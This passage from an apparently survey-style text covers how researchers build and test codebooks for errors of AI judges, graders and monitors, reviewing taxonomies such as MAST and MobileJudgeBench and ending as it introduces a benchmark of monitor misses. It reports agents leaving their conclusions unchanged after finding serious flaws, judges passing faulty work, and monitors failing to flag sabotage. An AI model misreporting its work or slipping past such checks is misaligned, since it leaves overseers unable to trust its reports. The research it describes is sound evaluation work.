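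In and colleagues hired three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 failed runs. The experts also wrote down why each step was wrong and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them instead of taking a vote. Steps that all three experts marked go to the top of the repair list, and the others stay on it with lower priority.

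The experts disagreed, but the figures do not show that their disagreement was legitimate. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance about perspective, so some may have marked only decisive steps while others marked every flaw. Experts could also have missed something, since the runs in one of the two groups averaged 33 steps. The study does not report whether the experts would have marked the same steps a second time, or whether they accepted one another's reasons after reading them. The annotators in AgentRx had a definition of the critical failure and agreed closely, but their task was narrower and the two results are not directly comparable.

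The argument is nonetheless convincing for some judge errors. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap hotel, and a judge fails the run because the agent chose the second-cheapest. One coder blames the judge for reading "cheap" as "cheapest", and another blames the scoring form for not defining "cheap". Both explanations fit the record, and improving either the judge or the form might prevent the next error. If a third coder breaks the tie, the table will show only one cause and omit the other, along with the possible fix it suggests.

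Reading the coders' reasons can help to separate such cases from mistakes. If one coder says that the judge never received a screenshot and another says that it did, researchers can check the saved input and should remove the wrong label. If the coders agree on what happened but differ on what the judge or its designers should have done, more evidence may not resolve the disagreement. Researchers can then keep both labels, along with the reasons in the coders' own words, because a merged summary can hide the disagreement. For example, In and colleagues kept the share of experts who marked each step, but they also used a language model to combine the experts' explanations into a single reason.

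## Writing and testing category definitions

Facets and yes-or-no labels help only if coders understand each category in the same way, and a coder outside the research team may have only the written definition to work from. Much of the disagreement in the accident and software studies came from vague or overlapping definitions. These faults are hard to see until people apply the definitions, so researchers write and test a codebook in repeated rounds.

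### From open reading to a frozen codebook

A full cycle has eight steps:

1. Read a varied set of cases and note in plain words what the evaluator got wrong, without a list of categories.
2. Group the notes into draft categories.
3. Write a definition for each category.
4. Have at least two coders label the same cases separately.
5. Go through the disagreements and find the reason for each.
6. Revise the definitions, and relabel the earlier cases under the new version.
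7. Freeze the codebook.
8. Give it to people who took no part in the earlier steps, have them label cases that nobody has used yet, and report their agreement.

Agreement in step 4 mainly helps researchers find faults in the draft. Step 8 shows how well the definitions work without their authors.

Disagreements in step 5 arise because a coder missed a line in the log, the record lacks the evidence to decide, or the definition allows both answers. Only the last problem requires a new definition. If a team rewrites an entry every time a coder makes a mistake, the codebook will become too long to remember.

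Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) followed most of this cycle in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They collected 397 failures of AI agents from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, and sorted them into 65 types. They merged labels that named the same mechanism and split labels whose cases looked alike but had different causes or remedies. After each change, they went back to the records they had already coded. In pilot coding, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, so they added rules for these cases and froze the procedure. A second coder, who had practised on other cases and could not see the earlier labels, then coded 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from papers. Kappa for the failure type was 0.65 for the GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from papers. That is respectable for 65 types, but only one of the two coders was new, and the cases came from the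 collection used to develop the taxonomy.

Open reading can also be used to check a finished taxonomy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several AI agents try to agree on an answer. Three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates before they saw any categories, so they weren't looking only for faults on a list. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's fine categories and 98.1% fitted a broad one. The research team matched the errors to the categories, and could have raised both figures by being generous.

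### Rewriting "judge was too lenient"

Suppose a draft codebook for judge errors has the entry "Judge was too lenient: the judge accepted work that it should have rejected." Every false acceptance fits this entry, so it records only the direction of the error. The name also implies that the judge applied a low standard, when it may never have checked the requirement that the work failed. Coders who tried to use the entry for only some false acceptances would have to rely on their own idea of strictness.

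Coders can more easily agree on what the judge wrote about the requirement that the agent failed to meet. If the judge gave an explanation, there are three possibilities:

| Category | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement not mentioned | The judge wrote nothing about the unmet requirement | The task asks for the nearest car park. The agent picks one without comparing distances, and the judge writes only that it found a car park. |
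| Requirement wrongly reported as met | The judge wrote that the agent met it | The agent leaves the cereal in the cart, and the judge writes that it bought the cereal. |
| Unmet requirement excused | The judge wrote that the agent did not meet it, but passed the run | The judge writes that the cereal is still in the cart, but that the agent did most of the task. |

Coders label each unmet requirement separately, so a verdict that overlooks two requirements gets two labels. This rule also settles how to label the real cereal case, which coders could otherwise file under an overlooked instruction, an invented event or both. A different repair might help with each category: a checklist of requirements for the first, a demand for evidence for the second, and an explicit rule on unfinished work for the third.

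Each category still needs a full entry. The one for "requirement not mentioned" could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The judge passed a run in which the agent failed to meet a stated requirement, and the judge's explanation does not mention that requirement. |
| Required evidence | Quote the requirement from the task or scoring form, and cite the step or final state that shows the agent did not meet it. |
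| Exclusions | Do not use this if the reference label is in doubt, or if neither the task nor the scoring form contains the requirement. |
| Boundary rule | "The agent completed every step" does not count as a mention. A sentence about this particular requirement does, even if it uses other words. If it is false, use "wrongly reported as met". |
| Clear example | The car park case above. |
| Borderline example | The judge writes that the agent chose "a convenient car park". Use this category, because "convenient" could refer to price or opening hours. |
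| Cannot tell | Use this if the judge gave no explanation, or if the saved explanation breaks off. |

The required evidence keeps coders from inferring faults that the record does not support, a mistake that Goode and colleagues' coders made. Exclusions keep out cases that resemble a category but do not belong in it. The two overlapping TRAIL definitions that Madvil and colleagues quote have no exclusions, so a coder who finds that one category fits has no reason to consider the other.

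Boundary rules and borderline examples matter most where two categories meet. In Li and colleagues' codebook, a failed call to an outside service counts as the agent's fault if the agent invented an argument, and as an external fault if the service was down. A third label, "mixed", covers cases where both sides contributed and cases where the evidence does not show which side was mainly responsible. Separate labels would be better, because more evidence could resolve the second kind of case but not the first.

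The "cannot tell" category needs its own rules, or coders will use it to avoid hard decisions. Asking them to name the missing evidence discourages this, and their answers show the developer what to save next time.

### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies the failures of systems in which several AI agents work together. Its categories describe agents rather than evaluators, but several later studies have adapted it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the taxonomy was made. The researchers first collected 150 traces, or records of runs, from five systems working on programming and maths tasks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six experts read them, each spending over 20 hours. They used grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers start without hypotheses,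 label what they observe, and keep comparing and regrouping the labels until further cases yield nothing new.

Three experts then tested the draft in three rounds. In each round they separately labelled five traces, chosen at random from the original collection, then met to resolve their disagreements by rewording, adding, merging or removing categories. The meetings took about ten hours, or 40 minutes per trace, not counting the labelling. They ended with 14 failure modes in three groups. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.88 in what the authors call the final rounds. Because the experts revised the definitions between rounds, that average may partly reflect agreement on wording they later changed.

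They also report a kappa of 0.79 for two systems that had played no part in building the taxonomy. According to the methods section, this figure comes from an additional round of human coding with the finished taxonomy. A reader could easily mistake it for a second test of the automated annotator, because the introduction gives it directly after that annotator's agreement with people. The round probably covered about six traces, since the paper's released set has 21 human-labelled traces and the earlier rounds account for 15.

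### Why the authors of a taxonomy agree more than outsiders

The drop from 0.88 to 0.79 is small, and the definitions worked on unfamiliar systems without changes, which is encouraging. But Cemri and colleagues mention new systems and tasks and don't mention new coders. People who have spent ten hours arguing about 15 traces remember how they settled each case, even if they never wrote the decision down, so their agreement may not come from the written definitions alone.

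An outsider with only MAST's definitions might confuse two of its categories. "No or incomplete verification" is the partial or complete omission of proper checking, and "incorrect verification" is a failure to adequately validate or cross-check important information. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that one system's reviewing agents approved after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, although it broke when someone played it. They classify this as incomplete verification, but an outsider could reasonably choose "incorrect verification" because the agents did check the program and wrongly approved it.

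Cemri and colleagues kept revising until agreement was high, which also tends to inflate the reported figure. Each round produced only 70 yes-or-no decisions per coder (five traces and 14 modes), so agreement varies by chance from round to round, and a high result may be partly luck. Fifteen traces are also too few to test the rare categories. Withholding information from another agent makes up 0.85% of failures in the full dataset, so the coders may not have seen a single case.

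No one appears to have given the finished MAST definitions to a fresh group of people and measured their agreement. The nearest evidence comes from studies that changed the categories. Luan and colleagues derived four categories from MAST and had annotators practise on labelled examples before coding. Their kappa for the primary category was 0.62, well below MAST's 0.88, even though there were fewer categories to confuse. But their annotators had a different task, choosing the category that would best guide repair, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the advantage of having written the definitions.

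Moving a taxonomy to a new setting also means rewriting it. Dong and colleagues adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer. They removed the category for disobeying an assigned role, because a lone agent has no role to overstep, and added one for mistakes in locating things on the screen. They also split "step repetition" into a planning fault, when the agent fails to make a new plan, and a checking fault, when it ignores feedback. The original kappa no longer applies after changes like these, so the new version needs its own test.

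### How much detail coders can agree on

Even a clear definition can require more detail than coders can supply. In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), coders checked step-by-step instructions written by language models, on subjects from cooking to property law. They looked for critical failures, meaning faults serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. In early pilots, alpha was 0.273. Many coders treated any difference from a reference text as critical, while others missed obvious faults in fluent writing, such as an instruction to cut a board into equal pieces and then put the largest on top.

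Chang and colleagues improved the training and added examples on both sides of the boundary. They also gave candidates a short test and chose the three who understood the task best. On 200 new sets of instructions, agreement on whether there was any critical failure rose to an alpha of 0.593. The better materials probably helped, but the coders had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the materials.

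When Chang and colleagues required the same three coders to agree on *where* the first failure occurred, alpha fell to 0.307. One of their examples suggests why. Instructions for selling a share in a flat left out a compulsory 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond. Two coders can agree that this omission ruins the instructions, but one may place the failure at the step before the gap and the other at the step after. A rule such as "assign an omission to the first step that should have come after it" might recover some of the lost agreement.

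Errors are sometimes easier to locate. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in groups of AI agents, the annotators' first, independent labels had an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the exact step. Location may be easier in agent runs, which have numbered steps, than in a text with something missing. Even so, annotators and AI judges in *MASIF* (2026), which catalogues less obvious failures in such groups, disagreed mostly about how finely to divide errors and where one event ended, and less about errors plainly visible in the record.

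How consistently coders apply a category also depends on the kind of evidence it requires. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoResearchEval, a set of 800 runs in which AI agents carried out whole research projects. Experts developed 45 failure patterns, and three of the experts tested the patterns on 50 runs in five rounds, ending with a kappa of 0.85. They seem to have used the same 50 runs in every round, in which case the last round partly tested their memory of earlier discussions. Fei and colleagues report that coders agreed more easily on failures that leave an artefact, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures that require a judgement about the agent's thinking. For this reason, they treat the group of patterns called "cognitive depth and adaptability" as less certain. They don't give separate agreement figures for the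 two kinds of failure, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Their most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, belongs to that less certain group. An agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then reports the conclusion unchanged. Yet a coder can check for this by comparing the agent's review with its conclusion. "Skeptical reasoning deficit", in the same group, is harder to check. Because of a tenfold unit error, one agent concluded that a kind of battery wear was undetectable, contradicting a published result. A coder can confirm the unit error, but has to judge whether the contradiction should have made the agent suspicious. The name of a group is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and researchers need to look at what a coder must establish to apply each definition.

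Falling back on broad counts is safe only if agreement on them shows that annotators can tell when a category applies. In Pitre and colleagues' study, annotators' sets of labels overlapped by an average of 82% at the broad level and 73% at the fine level. But the study's automatic labelling assigned one broad category to 94.9% of failed debates and another to 83.4%. Two annotators who gave every debate just these two labels would have overlapped completely.

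### When to stop adding categories

Researchers who build categories from cases usually stop at saturation, the point where more reading yields no new category. Pitre and colleagues tested how soon this happens. They had 3,211 failed debates, labelled with 26 fine categories under broader headings, and drew random samples of different sizes to see how many categories appeared at least once:

| Debates sampled | Broad categories found | Fine categories found |
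|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |

Fifty cases were therefore enough for an outline, and the last few categories took thousands. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a category occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random cases is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Agents misread the output of a tool in only 14 of the 3,211 debates. A sample of 50 debates has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has about an 89% chance. A team that reads 50 cases, finds nothing new in the last 20 and declares saturation may well have missed several categories this rare.

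The curve also somewhat understates how large a sample researchers need. It shows how quickly a sample contains an example of a category that they have already defined. Someone reading without the list would have to recognise a single odd case as a new kind of error, and one example is far too few to test whether coders agree on the category. Fei and colleagues kept two patterns that occurred in one and three of their 800 runs, all of them borderline cases. They say that including these patterns implies nothing about how common they are. Nobody could estimate coder agreement from so few examples either.

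Saturation applies only to the kind of material the team has read. Li and colleagues judged that 39 of 50 random failures from their GitHub collection did not fit any category in MAST. Many GitHub failures involve outside services and infrastructure, which MAST was not designed to cover, and Li and colleagues were comparing it with their own taxonomy. Still, a team that developed categories for judges of phone agents can expect gaps when it studies monitors of programming agents.

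It usually makes sense to stop adding categories when new cases no longer suggest one that would lead to a different fix. Rare but dangerous errors are an exception. For example, a monitor's failure to flag sabotage deserves a category even if there are no recorded examples, and researchers can create test cases to check whether coders recognise it.

### Cases that fit nowhere

Some later cases will not fit the categories, however long the team reads. Without a residual category, coders have to force these cases into the nearest category, as the coffee company's judge did with cart defects. "Other" is for errors that the coder understands but cannot place, while "cannot tell" is for missing evidence. Combining the two would make it unclear whether the taxonomy needs another category or the developer needs better logs.

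Asking for a one-sentence description with each "other" label makes the category useful later. While developing their taxonomy, Fei and colleagues tracked how often an issue was assigned no pattern. They added a pattern whenever the same unlabelled behaviour recurred, and froze the list when no new candidates appeared.

A large residual category also makes the ranking of the named categories less certain. Li and colleagues use general codes for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism. The general code for external faults was the third most common in the GitHub data, with 77 cases. The top two types had 315 and 178 cases and would stay first and second however those 77 were divided. The next types had 70 or fewer, and their order could easily change.

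A small residual can make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is. After freezing their codebook, Li and colleagues applied it to 69 failures from newer papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. This is a good test of coverage, and few studies run one. But the types include general codes, so a failure could fit one without anyone identifying its mechanism. The result also doesn't show whether two coders would have chosen the same type for each failure.

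### Agreement and shallow categories

Some qualitative researchers object to judging categories by intercoder agreement at all. They argue that a perceptive reading of a case depends on the reader's background, and that two people who code identically may only have learned to notice the same surface features. A team that revises its codebook until kappa is high will also be tempted to merge or drop the categories that require the most interpretation, even if those categories matter most.

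MAST illustrates the objection, because grounded theory traditionally aims at an explanation but here produced a list. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis in the era of language models, classes MAST as work that finds patterns across cases without adding interpretive explanations. Elsewhere in their paper, Cemri and colleagues suggest that agents communicate badly because they fail to model what other agents need to know, but the kappa of 0.88 does not test this idea. Coders can agree that one agent never told another which username format to use and still disagree about why. Similarly, Fei and colleagues' kappa measures agreement on their 45 patterns but does not test their conclusion that the patterns share a single cause, agents' inability to monitor and correct their own work.

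The objection is convincing about the limits of what agreement can show, but it is a much weaker reason not to measure agreement when researchers want to count faults. A reader who learns that a fault occurred in most runs needs to know whether other coders would have found roughly the same number. An interpretation can be useful without becoming a category, and researchers can argue for it in prose, with the cases that support it and those that don't.

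Researchers can also guard against shallow categories by recording every merger they make to raise agreement and checking whether errors that now share a label need different fixes. For example, merging the three categories for unmet requirements back into "judge was too lenient" would make agreement nearly perfect, because every miss would fit. But an engineer could no longer tell from the count whether the judge needs a checklist or a rule about unfinished work.

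## Existing taxonomies of AI judge and monitor errors

Researchers have classified AI evaluators' errors by what a judge overlooked, which grades it confused, what was wrong with a test, and what kind of misconduct a monitor missed. Most of these taxonomies were by-products of studies with another purpose, such as ranking judges or cleaning training data. Of the taxonomies described here, only the one in Wang and colleagues' study of smartphone agents includes a measure of how well people agree on categories of judge error.

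### Seven categories in MobileJudgeBench

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench, a dataset of 931 runs by four agents that attempted 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. For the error analysis, they used five judge designs from earlier benchmarks and left out their own plain judge. They classified a run only if at least four of the five designs misjudged it, because such errors are unlikely to come from the wording of one prompt. For each of these runs, they read the task, the true outcome, the screenshots and all five judges' explanations, and chose one of seven categories. They did this separately for judges built on GPT-5-mini and on Qwen2.5-VL.

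| Category | Definition | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | **30** | **7** |
| Last-frame anchoring | The judge relies on the final screenshot and misses earlier evidence of success | The agent creates the requested folder, then moves to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The judge applies a stricter standard than the benchmark does | The task is to start chatting. The judge expects a sent message, but the benchmark requires only an open message screen | 9 | 4 |
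| Invisible state change | The agent finished the task, but no screenshot shows the change | The agent adds songs to a queue and never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | No screenshot confirms an important action, though the final state is consistent with it | No screen shows the agent making a profile private | 2 | 1 |
| **Misses** | | | **18** | **71** |
| Constraint violation | The judge overlooks a specific condition | The task asks for the nearest car park, and the agent opens any car park | 5 | 27 |
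| Partial completion | The judge accepts work that meets only some of the requirements | The agent types a note correctly but does not save it | 5 | 27 |
| Surface UI match | The judge accepts a screen because it looks right | The agent opens a page of flights but does not identify the cheapest | 8 | 17 |

Only 22 runs are in both columns, so the taxonomy rests on 104 different runs.

GPT-5-mini was also strict and Qwen lenient in the full results. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that the five designs gave about 780 wrong verdicts with GPT-5-mini, 72% of which were false alarms. With Qwen, they gave about 830, 70% of which were misses, compared with 91% in the hard cases.

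But the error profile depends on the judge's design as well as on the model. The supposedly strict GPT-5-mini was lenient in the SPA-Bench design, which gives the judge every screenshot, and made roughly 65 misses and 22 false alarms. Most of its false alarms came from two other designs, both from the A3 benchmark. A developer who chose GPT-5-mini to avoid misses could therefore still get many of them.

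Some of the false alarms may come from incomplete records or unclear tasks rather than from the judge. In "invisible state change" and "verification gap", the judge had no picture of what it was supposed to confirm. In "unfamiliar success state", the task did not specify the benchmark's standard. These three categories make up 18 of GPT-5-mini's 30 false alarms. A gate like the one in Dong and colleagues' audit might have sorted some of them into "unclear" or "broken task" before anyone asked why the judge erred. Fixing them would require better records and clearer tasks, and a better judge might not help at all.

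"Last-frame anchoring" has a different problem, because it combines failures by judges that received different material. Two of the five judge designs received only the last screenshot, one of them with a written summary of the steps. The other three received screenshots or text from earlier in the run. At least four designs had to fail for a case to be included, so every case in this category includes failures by at least two of those three and at least one of the two that had no earlier screenshots.

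### Testing the kappa of 0.957

Two raters used the written definitions to classify 30 of the hard cases (10 false alarms and 20 misses), and their agreement gave the kappa of 0.957. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the definitions, which they say describe concrete, observable behaviour.

Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for 29 agreements out of 30 is fairly wide, from about 83% to over 99%. At the lower end, kappa would be about 0.78. The sample is also too small to test the rarest category, "verification gap", which accounts for 3 of the 37 false alarms. A random ten of the 37 would probably include one such case or none.

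The raters also knew the true outcome of every run, and therefore whether the judge's error was a miss or a false alarm. Each category belongs to only one of these directions, so the raters were choosing among four categories or three, rather than all seven. Two people who knew the direction and guessed the category would agree on about 31% of such a sample and have a kappa of about 0.16. This advantage matters little here, because Wang and colleagues also report kappa within each direction, at 1.000 for false alarms and 0.924 for misses.

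A more serious limit is that only the hard cases have been classified. They account for 190 to 240 of the roughly 780 wrong verdicts with GPT-5-mini, and 310 to 390 of the 830 with Qwen. The unclassified errors include all those that only one, two or three designs made. Coders could find an error made by a single judge harder to classify than one shared by four, because it may depend on how that judge read one sentence. Shared errors often have an obvious source in the run, such as a final screen that looks finished.

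The published definitions may explain the one disagreement, which was between "surface UI match" and "constraint violation". They list "cheapest" as a constraint that a judge may overlook, but their example of a surface match is a judge that accepted a page of flights when the task asked for the cheapest, so a coder could defend either label. The unsaved note is similarly ambiguous, because the judges accepted it on the basis that the editor looked right. The definitions have no rule for choosing between these categories. With Qwen, the three kinds of miss have 27, 27 and 17 cases, so reading the boundary differently could change which kind is most common.

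The figure is therefore good evidence that two people can sort widely shared errors the same way, but not that the categories would work as well on a random sample of all wrong verdicts. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the two raters helped write the definitions.

### Sorting errors by the grades a judge confused

In *RUMBA*, Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) avoided most questions about why a judge erred. RUMBA tests whether chatbots remember what a user told them in long conversations. It has 1,543 questions in Russian, with an English translation. An AI judge compares each answer with a stored answer and gives one of four grades: wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra details. A program then counts wrong and incomplete answers as fails and the rest as passes.

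A linguist went through the cases in which the judge's grade differed from a human's and recorded the true grade and the given grade. The Russian judge, POLLUX, had 77 such errors. The English judge, DeepSeek-R1, had 96. Four grades allow twelve kinds of confusion, and eleven of them occurred. Grouped by their effect on the final verdict, they look like this:

| Effect of the wrong grade | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
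|---|---|---|
| Failed an acceptable answer (false alarm) | 37 | 11 |
| Passed a faulty answer (miss) | 21 | 36 |
| No change in pass or fail | 19 | 49 |
| **Total** | **77** | **96** |

POLLUX is the stricter judge. For example, it graded 19 correct answers as incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 is more lenient and fully accepted 21 wrong answers. The bottom rows show that which judge looks better can depend on how errors are defined. POLLUX gave fewer wrong grades, but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer wrong verdicts (47, compared with 58 for POLLUX). Half of DeepSeek-R1's errors had no effect on the benchmark's accuracy score, and 30 of them were wrong answers that it graded as incomplete. The comparison is only approximate because the two judges read different languages and Shevtsova and colleagues excluded some of DeepSeek-R1's cases.

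One person did all the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. A second coder would probably agree well on most categories, because the given grade is on record and the coder has to decide only the true grade. The categories also cannot overlap, since each answer has one true grade and one given grade. Most disagreements would be about whether an answer is "wrong" or "incomplete".

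The linguist's cases are also grouped, more loosely, by the fault in the judge's reasoning. In 50 of POLLUX's errors and 87 of DeepSeek-R1's, the judge was wrong about whether the answer had the same core meaning as the stored one. This category nearly restates the judge's task, and because it holds 91% of one judge's errors, it does not help anyone choose a fix. A more useful category covers 21 of POLLUX's errors, in which the reasoning was mostly plausible but the grade did not follow from it. A coder can check for this by reading the explanation, and a developer could add a step that compares the grade with the explanation before accepting the grade.

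### Overlooked and invented requirements

Many evaluations divide a task into separate requirements, together called a rubric, and ask a judge about one requirement at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such questions. Each question asked whether a long research report or the record of a programming agent's work met a single requirement. The programming records averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). The best models scored 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on programming, averaged over met and unmet requirements.

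The researchers read leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge treats partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a condition that is not in the requirement, such as a particular wording.

One of their examples appears to be a case of partial satisfaction. An agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge had to check whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions to the user. It passed the agent for keeping the key secret and overlooked that the explanation had revealed the rule.

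These categories partly restate the direction of the error, since partial satisfaction produces misses and requirement expansion produces false alarms. They also don't cover every error, because a judge can miss a fault without finding any partial evidence, for instance by not checking at all. Peng and colleagues don't report how often each category occurs or how well coders agree on them. The paper's kappa of 0.808 is for the reference labels, where two groups of annotators decided whether each output met its requirement.

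The same model can tend towards different errors on different types of task. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. These differences and the SPA-Bench result above are a reason to measure a judge's error profile on the tasks it will grade.

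Leading judges also fail on different cases. The errors of these three models overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on programming. The overlap between the two models in MobileJudgeBench was similar, at 22 of 104 runs. A study that classified only shared errors would therefore miss most of each model's errors.

Distinguishing the two modes could still help in fixing judges. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that told judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On programming tasks, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. This would be expected if Qwen had been overlooking requirements and Kimi had not, but the paper does not report which kind of error each model made.

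*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,486 questions about whether a response follows an instruction into 13 kinds of requirement, such as length limits, tone and the order of items. GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of the questions about tone but only 61.3% of those about order, while another judge, gpt-oss-120b, was right on 94.7% of the questions about order. On questions about format and about keeping to an assigned role, all four judges compared did worse than their own average for the group of questions.

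Because the kind of requirement in this scheme does not depend on the judge's answer, researchers can assign it before any judge has erred and then calculate an error rate for each kind. A list of errors alone does not include the total number of judgments needed to calculate these rates. But a low score on order could mean either that the judge overlooked a wrong order or that it objected to a right one. Small differences in scores may also come from the reference labels, which AI models produced. In a check of 160 questions, people agreed with 85% of these labels (kappa = 0.70).

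### Tests that reject correct code

Programming tasks usually have scripted tests instead of an AI judge, and these tests also accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether it is rewarded. The tests come from the original developers' fix, so they may require details that only those developers knew.

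In the audit, two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, first rated every check that a correct fix had to pass. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty if its tests rejected a fix that the model considered reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) could raise false alarms.

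Zhang and colleagues sort these faults into four causes and allow several for one task:

- About half of the faulty tasks had tests for behaviour that the description does not ask for.
- About a fifth depended on an interface that the description does not specify, such as a private function.
- About a fifth required an exact piece of text. In one task the agent had to add a warning, and the tests accepted only the original developers' wording.
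- About a fifth required an arbitrary design choice.

The causes are closely related. The wording of a warning is both an exact piece of text and an arbitrary choice, so coders would need a rule for whether to record one cause or both.

Several of the paper's figures measure agreement on whether a test is faulty at all, not on the four causes. The two AI models agreed on which tasks had a suspicious check with a kappa of 0.80. Two of the researchers then judged a sample of checks without seeing the audit's verdicts, and their kappa was 0.89. Both considered 33 of the 45 suspicious checks unfair, so the models may have flagged somewhat too many.

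The audit includes a validity check that most taxonomies lack. If a test is unfair because the task description leaves something out, adding the missing information should let more fixes pass. The researchers did this for a group of tasks and had the same model try each one eight times before and after. The average number of successes rose by 2.1 on these tasks and did not change on unmodified ones. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven.

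Misses, meaning wrong fixes that passed the tests, were harder to establish. Of 1,854 different fixes that passed, 26.1% were wrong by a strict standard, which required both models to label the fix incorrect and a script to show that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% remained undecided. The two models agreed less on this question (kappa of 0.50), and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled far more fixes incorrect than Claude did (1,088 to 705).

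Separating the two directions of error was useful because the repairs had different effects. A model trained on audited tasks, with most of the unfair tests removed, scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than one trained on the original tasks. Adding new tests to catch wrong fixes made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the weak evidence from Wang and colleagues that misses do more harm in training. But the new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes in a sample, so misses may still matter a great deal.

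### Biases that appear only across many verdicts

Lists of judge errors often include biases. AI judges became popular after the MT-Bench benchmark appeared in 2023. Wang and colleagues name three biases that researchers have since identified: *position bias* (favouring an answer because of where it appears), *verbosity bias* (favouring longer answers) and *self-preference* (a judge favouring its own answers).

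Position, length and self-preference biases differ in kind from categories such as "overlooked a condition". Suppose a judge wrongly prefers the first of two answers, which is also longer and was written by the same model that is judging. Any of the three biases could explain this error, and so could a simple misreading of the content. A coder could not tell from the record which explanation is right.

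Researchers detect a bias by changing one thing, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding an answer without adding content, and comparing many verdicts. For self-preference, they can compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with human verdicts on the same answers. The result describes the judge's behaviour over a set of cases, including correct verdicts, since a judge that favours the first answer will be right whenever the first answer is better. A taxonomy that starts from a list of errors leaves out these correct verdicts.

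Position bias is a partial exception, because a researcher can swap the order of the answers in a single case and repeat the test a few times. If the verdict reliably changes with the order, a coder can record that for the case. There is no equally clean test for self-preference, because a researcher can't change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges, using models released up to March 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The result ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same family can differ greatly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125.

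The measure has a simple interpretation if there are no ties. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs in which the judge chooses whichever answer comes first, in both orders, and $f_2$ the share in which it chooses whichever comes second. All other pairs give each position one win, so

$$\text{position bias} = \left|P(\text{first wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

A bias of 0.192 therefore means that the order decided the verdict in at least 38% of pairs. A bias near zero could mean that the order never matters, or that the judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others, so it helps to also report how often verdicts change when the order does. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 25% to 50% of verdicts changed.

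Repeating a judgment in the same order does not reveal the bias. The two most biased judges in the study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both had a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same cases again.

Verbosity bias was tiny by comparison. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The researchers contrast this with much larger effects in work from 2023, so older lists that treat verbosity as a leading fault of AI judges may be out of date. However, the evidence is weaker than for position bias because nobody changed the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. If the longer answers in the data tended to be worse, a judge biased toward longer answers could still show a correlation near zero.

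It makes sense to report these biases as rates for each judge, next to the table of coded errors. If a codebook lists "position bias" beside "overlooked a condition", coders will have to guess between them, because one error can easily fit both.

### What a monitor missed and why

A miss by a monitor raises two questions: what kind of misconduct escaped, and why the monitor did not flag it. AutoMonitor-Bench, the dataset of Yang and colleagues, answers the question about kind. Its samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a good and a bad response to the same task, and fall into three types:

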